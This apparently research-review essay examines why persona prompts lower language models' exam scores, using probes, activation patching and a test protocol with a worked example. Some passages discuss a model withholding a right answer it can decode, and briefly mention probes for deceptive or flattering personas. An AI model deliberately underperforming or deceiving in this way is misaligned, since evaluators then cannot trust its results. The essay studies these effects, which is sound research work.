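In a June 2026 study, Sturgeon and colleagues used probes to examine whether a model playing a character comes to represent the character's beliefs as true. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B played 15 characters. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

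The researchers had a language model write 120 statements per character in each of several categories. They mainly compared false statements the character would have believed with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. Since both kinds of statement are false, a difference between them can't come from their truth.

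They created the characters in four ways. The simplest was a system prompt describing the character's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge. The second put up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt. The third trained the model further on 300 answers written in character. The deepest, called Open Character Training, trained the model to follow a description of the character's voice and worldview, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.

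The system prompt was enough to make Llama answer as the character every time the researchers asked about things like its name, birthplace and occupation. So if its representation of truth stayed the same, that wasn't because it had ignored the prompt.

They trained the probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, then placed each new statement in the user's part of a chat and read the hidden state at its last token. For the trained versions, they scaled the scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

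They also tested how firmly the models held the false beliefs. In the challenge test, they made the model state the belief and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A language model judged whether the tested model stood by its claim. In another test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the belief.

| Result for the character's false beliefs | Trained on answers | Open Character Training |
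|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | | |
| Rise in truth score | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Defended when challenged | 14.2% | 62.3% |
| Used in later reasoning | 34.5% | 70.1% |
| **Qwen 3 8B** | | |
| Rise in truth score | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Defended when challenged | 17.3% | 41.6% |
| Used in later reasoning | 26.4% | 53.8% |

Models given only a prompt defended the character's false beliefs even less often than models trained on answers. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting changes what a model says much more than what it represents as true, and that deeper training changes both. After training on answers, Llama defended 64.9 percent of the true statements its character would have accepted, so it didn't back down whenever someone disagreed. It often withdrew a false belief without dropping the character.

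Training Llama on harmful advice wasn't meant to create a character, but it changed the truth scores more than even Open Character Training did. After this training, Llama's scores for false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

However, prompting did affect the probe scores. For all 15 characters, scores fell less for falsehoods the character believed than for falsehoods the character would have rejected. With the system prompt, the difference averaged 0.86 on the probe's original scale, which isn't comparable with the 0-to-1 scale in the table. The role therefore affected the hidden states, but it didn't make the model represent the character's false beliefs as true.

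It is hard to say what that trace means. The character's beliefs are plausible falsehoods, and Llama's figures imply that they scored about 0.38 on the 0-to-1 scale even before the training on answers. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly measure how coherent or likely a statement sounds. They also report that Llama's scores fell in every category, including true statements, but that breakdown comes from layer 30, where the probe couldn't tell true from false in chat format. It could at layer 56, where they measured the 0.86 difference.

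The probe and the challenge test agreed only weakly on individual statements. The model defended about 7 percent of claims with low truth scores and 27 percent of those with high ones.

The study scored statements that the researchers supplied and didn't test whether a model in character could answer exam questions. A model playing Darwin could represent the aether claim as false and still calculate badly in a physics exam. The results make it less likely that a short persona prompt changes what a model represents as true, but they provide little evidence about whether the prompt disrupts reasoning.

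### Lost at the last step

A model can also fail to turn a correct judgment into a correct answer. In September 2026, Villuri and colleagues reported an extreme case with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. They asked it whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50 percent. Yet a probe of its hidden states separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96.

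Most of that information had also reached the model's output scores. Before it answers, a model scores every possible next token. Subtracting the score for NO from the score for YES gives a margin, and the model answers YES if the margin is above zero. The margin was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions, but usually higher for the valid ones (AUC 0.89). A higher cut-off, which the researchers had chosen using other problems, raised accuracy to 81 percent.

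A persona could shift the cut-off in the same way. A suspicious character might make the model answer NO more often even if it could still distinguish good conclusions from bad ones. On a multiple-choice exam, the persona might raise the score of one letter on every question. Researchers could check for this by subtracting each letter's average score before choosing the letter with the highest score.

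That correction won't fix every problem with letters. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen got an AUC of 0.03 for one order of the options. It almost always ranked the letters the wrong way round, so moving the cut-off couldn't help.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, found that models asked to recall something from the prompt sometimes held the right answer internally but failed to use it. Each prompt assigned values to names, such as "apple" to KEY1, then added filler text and asked for one of the values. When Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong value, a probe could recover the right one up to 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent by chance. With about 1,000 tokens of filler, the model got none of 400 questions right, but it got 399 right when the researchers repeated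 the correct value closer to the question. The prompts gave the model no persona, so these errors were not role-play.

Models also give wrong answers to factual questions when their hidden states rank the right ones higher. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models about 1,700 questions, with no personas. They measured how often a probe of the hidden states ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, and compared this with rankings based on the models' output probabilities. The probe did better by a relative 40 percent on average, ranging from 14 percent for the Llama model to 57 percent for Gemma. On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

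Villuri and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for probes over output scores in their larger models, only about 0.01 in AUC. Their models had to judge whether a conclusion followed, while those in the 2025 study had to recall facts such as who made a product. The gap seems to depend on the model and the task, so a persona study would have to measure it at its own neutral baseline. Only an increase from that baseline could count as an effect of the persona.

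Probe scores should also be high enough to rule out uncertainty. A probe that gives the right option 40 percent and each of the others 20 percent is weak evidence that the model recognised the answer. Liu and colleagues studied two older models in 2023 and found that confident disagreements between probe and answer were rare on two of three datasets. Probes were more accurate overall than the models' answers, largely because their confidence better matched how often they were right.

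### Do probes still work when the persona changes?

A probe trained on a model without a persona may give misleading results once the model adopts one. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested this with political personas in *Persona Perspectives*. They trained three kinds of truth probe on uncontroversial statements from Llama 3.1 8B with no persona, then applied them while the model answered as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican.

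The probes still worked on ordinary facts. Their accuracy was 94 to 99 percent with no persona and stayed high with both personas, except that one kind fell from 97 to 88 percent with the conservative persona.

The results were different for controversial claims. For claims that liberals usually endorse, the standard probe's median probability of truth was 86 percent with no persona and 98 percent with the liberal persona. With the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50 percent on all three kinds of probe. The statements and probes were the same each time, so the persona must have changed the hidden states. Most chemistry exam questions are probably closer to ordinary facts, but on a question about evolution, the probe might follow a creationist persona's view and give a misleading result.

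In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a direct instruction could reverse a probe's scores even on basic science. They told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. After a few examples, a probe trained without this instruction scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe may have been measuring whether an answer suited the conversation, as true answers normally do.

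A persona that calls for wrong answers could also make the probe point to the wrong option, even though the model might still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An in-character error would then look as if the model had lost the right answer. Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on examples both with and without the opposite-day instruction. During long role-play conversations, this probe stayed fairly stable on general facts but still reversed on questions about the topic of the role-play. The effect was much weaker when the text was clearly presented as a story.

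A probe's results also depend on its training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a Llama 3.3 70B probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUC of only 0.28 on ordinary truths, which means it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying in the study worked well on every one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth probes could fall to chance when the model had to count over a list of more than two items. So when a probe fails on a problem with several steps, the probe itself may be at fault.

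Probes may work better on new data if they are trained using differences between personas. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) first measured how a small Llama model's hidden states differed between honest and deceptive personas, and between critical and flattering ones. They then trained probes on only the main differences. These usually did better on new datasets than ordinary probes, although some did worse on data like their training data. The probes detected deception and flattery, so we don't know whether the method would help find exam answers.

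### Copying hidden states between runs

A probe can show that information is present, but not that it affects the answer. Activation patching tests this by changing part of the model's internal activity. Researchers run the model on a prompt that leads to the right answer and save the output of each internal component. They then run it on a nearly identical prompt that leads to a wrong answer, replacing one component's output with the saved version, and repeat this for each component. If the right answer's score rises, the replaced component accounts for some of the difference between the two original runs.

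Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, used this method to trace the effects of personas on MMLU. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. They gave it 16 student personas, such as "good student", "dumb student" and "Asian student", in prompts that differed by only one word. For each pair of personas, they used questions that the model got right with one and wrong with the other.

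Each layer of the model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes each word position separately. Patching had the largest effects in the MLPs of layers 1 to 3 and the attention parts of layers 9 to 11. Poonia and Jain suggest that the early MLPs build up the meaning of the identity word, which the middle layers then use when choosing an answer. They also tested the individual units of attention, called heads, and found eight with a strong positive effect on the right answer and four with a strong negative effect. Several of these heads attended particularly to words for race.

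The early-layer results are less informative than the middle-layer results, which suggest where the model passes the identity on. In the first MLP, patching only the identity word worked almost as well as patching every word. That is close to replacing "dumb" with "good" in the prompt, which we would expect to bring back most of the other persona's answers.

The personas also had very little effect on the scores. On average, the model gave the right answer a probability only 0.27 percentage points lower with the negative student personas than with the positive ones. On many of the selected questions, the model may have been almost undecided, so that changing one word was enough to change its answer. Patching in a neutral persona improved the answers, which Poonia and Jain interpret as evidence that some identities hamper the model's reasoning. But they had selected questions that the neutral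 persona got right, so making the run more like the neutral one would tend to improve the answers anyway.

This kind of patching can show where a persona affects an answer, but not whether the model is role-playing. A child persona could affect the answer through the same attention heads whether it led the model to imitate a child's mistake or disrupted its arithmetic.

Researchers can also test whether a model uses information by steering, which means adding a pattern found by a probe to the model's hidden states. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which of two tasks Gemma 3 27B would choose. When they strengthened the probe's pattern for one task and weakened it for the other, the model's chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1 to 99 percent. A random pattern of the same strength had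 no effect.

The pattern also controlled choices under six other personas, moving the average chance from about 5 to 95 percent. But each probe was biased towards the persona it was trained on. These were choices between tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that models use a similar pattern to pick exam answers. A persona study could use the same method to test whether the pattern behind a correct-answer probe affects the model's choice.

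### Decodable, used and withheld

Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the hidden states. The model uses that information if its answer depends on it, which researchers can test by changing the hidden states. The model withholds an answer if it makes an in-character error instead.

A model can contain a decodable answer that it doesn't use, as in the experiment with the names and values. It can also use the right answer to choose a wrong one, like a person faking memory loss who recognises the right option and picks another. In both cases, the model answers wrongly and a probe finds the right answer.

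Karim and colleagues propose a measure that helps explain the difference. Let V be the right answer, H the hidden state and Y the model's answer. I(V; H) is the amount of information that the hidden state gives about the right answer, and I(V; Y) is the amount that the model's answer gives. The efficiency η is the share of the available information that reaches the answer:

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

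Suppose each of four options is equally likely to be right and the hidden state always identifies the right one. The hidden state then carries 2 bits of information about which option is right. If the model always chooses C, its answers carry none, and η is 0. If the model always avoids the right option and chooses randomly among the other three, each answer rules out one option. Its answers then carry log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, so η is about 0.21.

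Scores below chance are therefore strong evidence that a model is consistently avoiding the right answer. But occasional avoidance is hard to tell from ordinary error by looking at the answers alone. A more direct test for a withheld answer is to keep the persona but tell the model that only correctness matters.

### What would support capability loss?

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly at baseline and 42 correctly with a persona, with no refusals. For simplicity, assume the 42 are all among the 70. The table gives invented figures for how often a probe ranks the right option first. The last two columns show two possible results with the persona.

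| Questions | Neutral baseline | Persona: answer still decodable | Persona: answer no longer decodable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 right in both | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| 28 right only at baseline | 92% | 88% | 38% |
| 30 wrong in both | 38% | 36% | 36% |

The 28 questions in the middle row matter most. If the probe's accuracy on them falls to 38 percent, that is about as poor as its accuracy on questions the model can't answer at baseline, which would be evidence of capability loss. The top row suggests that the probe still works when the model has the persona, although questions the model gets right may be easier for the probe.

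To show that the persona makes the model lose the right answer internally, researchers would have to repeat the baseline, because some of those 28 right answers may have been lucky guesses. They would also need far more than 28 questions and a new probe trained with the persona in place. If the new probe found the right answers, the old one had probably failed to transfer. The right option should also no longer rank first in the output scores, after correcting for any preference for particular letters. If it still ranked first, the model would have judged the question correctly and gone wrong at the last step.

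On problems with several steps, the researchers should compare hidden states at the same stage of the work with and without the persona. In the arithmetic study by Kudo and colleagues, the final answer usually became decodable only as the model wrote out the steps. If a persona makes the model skip those steps, the answer may be missing from the hidden states because the model never did the calculation. To check, the researchers could keep the persona, give the model the steps it wrote at baseline up to just before the result, and see whether the answer becomes decodable.

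Failing to decode the right answer from the hidden states is weak evidence of lost ability unless the model is trying to answer correctly. A model that imitates a careless child might never work out the right answer, and its hidden states would look the same as if it had lost the ability. The evidence is much stronger if the answer still can't be decoded when the prompt keeps the persona but says that only correctness matters. If the answer then appears in both the hidden states and the reply, the original error was part of the role-play.

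If the right answer can be recovered only from the model's hidden states, the persona has still caused capability loss as defined here, because the model is trying to answer correctly and can't. The loss would be in turning what it has worked out into an answer. A probe that finds the right answer therefore can't by itself rule out capability loss. No published study seems to have used probes this way to explain a persona's lower exam score.

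## How should a study combine these tests?

Each explanation for a lower score predicts the same result as another explanation on at least one test. A study therefore needs a combination of tests for which each explanation predicts a different set of results. The table covers questions that are scored as correct for the neutral model but not for the model with a persona. It includes scoring failure, where the model answers correctly but the scoring program can't read or match the answer.

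The last column is for an out-of-character question. The persona stays in the prompt, but the researchers tell the model to ignore what the character would say and give the correct answer. Within a column, cells with the same symbol († or ‡) are hard to tell apart.

| Cause | Free answers | Forced answers | Written reasoning | Probes | Out-of-character question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No option chosen | Mostly right † | The character can't or won't do it | Right option readable † | Mostly right † |
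| In-character error | Wrong option † | More wrong options, rarely below chance ‡ | Right answer dropped, or errors that look like slips † | Right option usually readable † | Mostly right † |
| Capability loss | Wrong option † | More wrong options ‡ | Slips and missing steps † | Right option unreadable, or readable but unused † | Still wrong |
| Scoring failure | Right answer in an unexpected format | Mostly right † | Sound working and a right answer | Right option readable † | Right when a person reads it † |

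In principle, a study can separate the four causes using only free answers and the out-of-character question. If the model refused, it chooses no option at first and the right one when asked out of character. If it made an in-character error, it chooses a wrong option first and then the right one. If it lost the capability, it is wrong both times. Researchers can detect a scoring failure by reading the first response.

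The other tests are mainly useful as checks. For example, making the model choose an answer letter can show that it could answer a question it refused. A model can also fail a question for two reasons at once. It may refuse in character when it couldn't have answered correctly anyway, and it will then still be wrong when asked out of character.

### The protocol

The basic comparison between the persona and the baseline has to be sound before any follow-up test can explain it.

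1. Give every condition the same questions and compare the results question by question. Otherwise, one condition may simply get easier questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates what this gains on a test of 164 programming problems. At about 50 percent accuracy, two models tested separately must differ by 11 points for the result to be statistically significant. Pairing the questions reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. McNemar's test, which *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* uses for its personas, suits paired results because it considers only the questions on which two conditions differ.

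2. Run the neutral baseline twice. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini produced different text about a quarter of the time even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make output repeatable, though different text can still contain the same answer. The first run identifies the questions that the neutral model can get right, but some of those answers will be lucky. The second run shows how many the model would lose anyway. Borderline questions are probably the least stable, since *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that run-to-run variation mattered most for words to which the model gave a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

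3. Add control personas that say nothing about ability, such as a name or a favourite colour. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that even these details could lower scores, so a drop under "a religious person" needs to be larger than the drop under the controls. The controls should also be about as long as the persona prompt. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave a model notes that named a wrong answer, and found that adding unrelated everyday sentences to the note reduced errors by 4 to 7 points.

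4. Word the persona in several ways and report each result. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, drew on 47 earlier papers to identify nine common types of persona prompt. These combine three ways of introducing a role (a direct instruction, a third-person description or an interview) with three ways of indicating a group, such as "a Hispanic woman" or "Ms. Garcia". Interviews and names led to less stereotyped self-descriptions and to survey answers closer to those of real people. The study didn't include exams, but the choice of wording could matter there too. At least one wording should say nothing about matching the character's knowledge, because that instruction invites in-character errors.

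5. Record refusals and unreadable answers separately, and read a sample of the responses that scored zero. In a test by Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, a misleading hint seemed to cut accuracy from 38.5 percent to zero. In fact, all 800 responses were correct. The program had rejected those that ended with a source marker, which the prompt had asked for and which the model added more often when it saw the hint.

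6. Shuffle the answer options, using the same order for the persona and the baseline on each question. Otherwise, a preference for one letter can look like a change in knowledge. Rearranging the options changed accuracy by less than a point when Cacioli asked three small models for honest answers, so this precaution may cost little at the baseline.

7. Choose the main comparisons in advance and correct for their number. Gupta and colleagues tested 19 personas on 24 exams at a significance level of 0.05. If no persona had any effect, 456 comparisons at that level would still produce about 23 false alarms. This hardly matters for the physically disabled persona, which did significantly worse than the able-bodied one on 23 of the 24 exams. It matters more for the African persona, which fell significantly below the baseline on only four. The simplest correction, known as Bonferroni, divides 0.05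 by the number of comparisons.

The fifth step needs particular care with reasoning models, which can use up their output limit before they answer. In the Igbo study, GPT-OSS 20B returned 11,826 empty responses out of 19,536. The study counted these as wrong, so it is unclear how much of the model's 8.5-point drop with personas was a real loss. GPT-OSS 120B had 5,640 empty responses, but when the researchers repeated those requests with a higher limit, it gave a valid letter every time.

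*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) puts refusals in the same category as unreadable answers and excludes both. This made little difference there because 99.9 percent of the responses had a valid answer, but in a persona study it could hide most of the persona's effect. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) handles unreadable answers more usefully. It sends them to a second language model, never counts them as wrong if they remain unreadable, and records which method produced each score. A persona study could do the same and label refusals separately.

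### A worked example

Suppose an exam has 500 four-option questions. The neutral model gets 350 right and the model with a persona gets 210 right, so the score falls from 70 to 42 percent. Assume that all 210 are among the 350. Of the other 140 questions that the neutral model gets right, the model with a persona refuses 70 and answers 70 incorrectly. The researchers have checked the responses and found no scoring failures.

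They first make the model choose an option on the 70 questions it refused, and it gets 60 right. They then repeat the 70 questions it had answered incorrectly, each in a new conversation with the out-of-character instruction, and it gets 40 right. That leaves 40 questions it has not answered correctly, 10 from the first group and 30 from the second.

The neutral model would also get some of the 350 questions wrong on a second attempt, so the researchers give it the same chances as the persona. They force it to answer the 70 questions that the persona refused. It answers the other 280 freely, and the researchers repeat any it misses with an instruction to give the correct answer. After this, 25 of its 350 answers are still wrong.

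| | Questions | Points of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Lost with the persona | 140 | 28 |
| Refusals recovered by forced answers | 60 | 12 |
| Errors recovered by the out-of-character question | 40 | 8 |
| Loss expected without a persona | 25 | 5 |
| Candidates for capability loss | 15 | 3 |

At most about 15 questions, or 3 points of the 28-point drop, may therefore reflect lost ability. Even on those questions, the model may instead have stayed in character despite the new instruction.

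The 15-question difference also has a margin of error. Suppose 12 questions are answered wrong in both the persona run and the second neutral run. Then 28 are wrong only with the persona and 13 only in the neutral run. The standard error of the difference is about √(28 + 13), or 6.4 questions, so the 95 percent interval for the persona's effect on these questions is roughly 2 to 28 questions, or half a point to five and a half points. Averaging several runs of each condition would narrow this range.

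### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that the persona still has its usual effect when the model answers the out-of-character question. If the instruction makes the model drop the persona, any damage to its reasoning may disappear too. Capability loss would then look like in-character error, and 15 would be too low. Asking for the correct answer in the character's voice is a partial check. If the model still gives the correct answer while speaking as a child, it probably hasn't dropped the persona completely.

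The first answer can also influence the second. Ni tested this with Qwen3.5-27B on borderline questions that it had got wrong. The model corrected 21.4 percent of its errors when it answered the same prompt afresh, but only 8.5 percent when it could see its first reasoning and answer and had to keep or change that answer. When given a short note naming the right answer, it corrected 80.2 percent of the errors if it couldn't see its earlier response, but only 23.3 percent if it could. Asking the second question in the same conversation could therefore leave many in-character errors uncorrected and make capability loss look larger than it is.

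A new conversation avoids that problem, but the model will correct some errors simply by trying again. If the persona model corrected 21.4 percent of its 70 errors this way, it would recover 15 without any new instruction, and only about 25 of the 40 recovered errors would be evidence of role-play. Ni's questions were borderline by design, so the rate on an ordinary exam could be quite different. The researchers can measure that rate by repeating the 70 questions with the persona and no other change.

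Some of the forced answers will be right by luck. If the model guessed whenever it didn't know and got 60 out of 70 right, it knew about 57 answers and guessed the other three. Forcing the model to pick a letter can also hide a loss of ability that appears only when it writes out its working, so the researchers should ask the refused questions again with the out-of-character instruction and room to reason.

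The example also assumes that the persona got none of the other 150 questions right. If it got 20 of them right, its total of 210 would include only 190 of the original 350, so it would have lost 160 questions even though the overall drop would still be 140. A question-by-question comparison would show this.

Finally, a wrong answer key can make a correct answer look like an error. Ni had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check 827 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and it disputed the official answer to 11.2 percent of them. Some of those objections may be mistaken, but it would still be sensible to repeat the analysis without the disputed questions, because the 15 candidates could include several of them.

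### Would the result apply to another model or wording?

Even a well-designed study could produce a result that holds only for its own model and prompts. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (September 2026), using 57 attributes, including age, values and health. They used seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each pair was the same model before and after it was trained to follow instructions.

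The models chose between two answers, A and B, to questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments. Zhou and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and measured the change in the log odds of A:

log odds = log(p(A) / p(B))

For example, suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.6 when given a cautious persona and 0.8 when given a risk-taking one. The log odds rise from 0.41 to 1.39, so the effect of the attribute is 0.98.

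Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict each effect after training by multiplying the effect before training by a number. The simplest version used one multiplier for everything, and a more detailed version used 171, one for each combination of attribute and question type. They fitted the multipliers on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones.

Persona effects were fairly predictable within a model. The single multiplier accounted for 62 to 79 percent of their squared size, depending on the model. The separate multipliers improved predictions significantly for two of the seven pairs, by 3.1 percentage points for OLMo-3 and 1.3 for Qwen2.5.

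The effects did not carry over well to other models. Effects measured directly in another model accounted for a median of only 47 percent. Zhou and colleagues also used the detailed multipliers from one pair to predict effects in another, adjusting only their overall strength. This did worse than fitting a single multiplier to the new pair in 40 of 42 cases, and significantly worse in 29 of them after correction for multiple comparisons. When they allowed a second adjustment, the detailed multipliers did neither significantly worse nor significantly better.

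Rewording the prompt also made earlier results less useful. New multipliers predicted the effects better than reused ones in all six pairs tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt did less harm, and the earlier pattern still helped in four of the six.

An attribute's effect also depended on what else the prompt included. In the models without further training, adding an attribute to a full profile had only 2 to 10 percent of the effect of using that attribute alone. So a result for "a religious person" may be of little use for predicting results for a religious character with a detailed biography.

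These questions had no right answers, the models were small, and the researchers measured only the probabilities of A and B. The study therefore doesn't show how exam scores would change, but it suggests that one model's result may not apply to another. A persona study should repeat its main comparison for every model and wording it draws conclusions about.

### Costs that accuracy can hide

In November 2026, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* compared the same tasks, drawn from real users' requests, with and without a persona. One task, given with and without the words "as a data scientist", asked for a way to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five rounds. Another language model scored the quality of the responses, and a program checked whether they followed explicit instructions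 such as a word limit or a required ending.

The table gives the change with a persona, in percentage points of each scale.

| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable result | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | +19.6 | +12.5 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
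| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |

All eight models followed instructions less reliably with a persona, and longer responses did not explain the drop. On an exam, this could cause scoring failures, though perhaps fewer than these figures suggest. The drop was mostly in following instructions about a response's content, and was smaller for instructions about its outer structure. An exam's closing phrase is probably closer to structure than content.

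The quality scores also depended partly on which model did the grading. When Gemini, GPT and Claude models graded 200 pairs of responses, the gains in expert depth and usable results remained, but the change in factual correctness was positive with some graders and negative with others. A persona study that uses a language model to grade answers should therefore check a sample with a different model, and preferably with people as well.

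### Without access to the model's internals

Probes and activation patching require access to hidden states, which usually means using a model with downloadable weights. Comparing the probabilities of answer letters needs less access, but the service has to provide those probabilities. To cut short or swap the model's reasoning, researchers must be able to see it and make the model continue from a chosen point, which some commercial services don't allow.

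All seven steps of the protocol work through an ordinary chat interface, as do forced answers and the out-of-character question. A study that uses only these methods can measure how often the model refuses and how many lost questions it can answer correctly with the persona still in the prompt. It can also estimate how many of those questions stay wrong beyond the number the neutral model would lose. In the worked example, the researchers could conclude that lost ability probably explains little of the drop in score, as long as the out-of-character question didn't remove the persona's effect.

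They couldn't tell whether the last 15 questions remained wrong because the model never worked out the answers, worked them out but failed to use them, or stayed in character. The model's statements about itself wouldn't settle this, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that a persona prompt changes a model's words much more than its internal states.

Probing an open model gives only weak evidence about how a closed one works, because Zhou and colleagues found that persona effects often differed even between open models of similar size. The evidence would be stronger if the open model first showed the same pattern of refusals, errors and recoveries as the closed one on the same questions.
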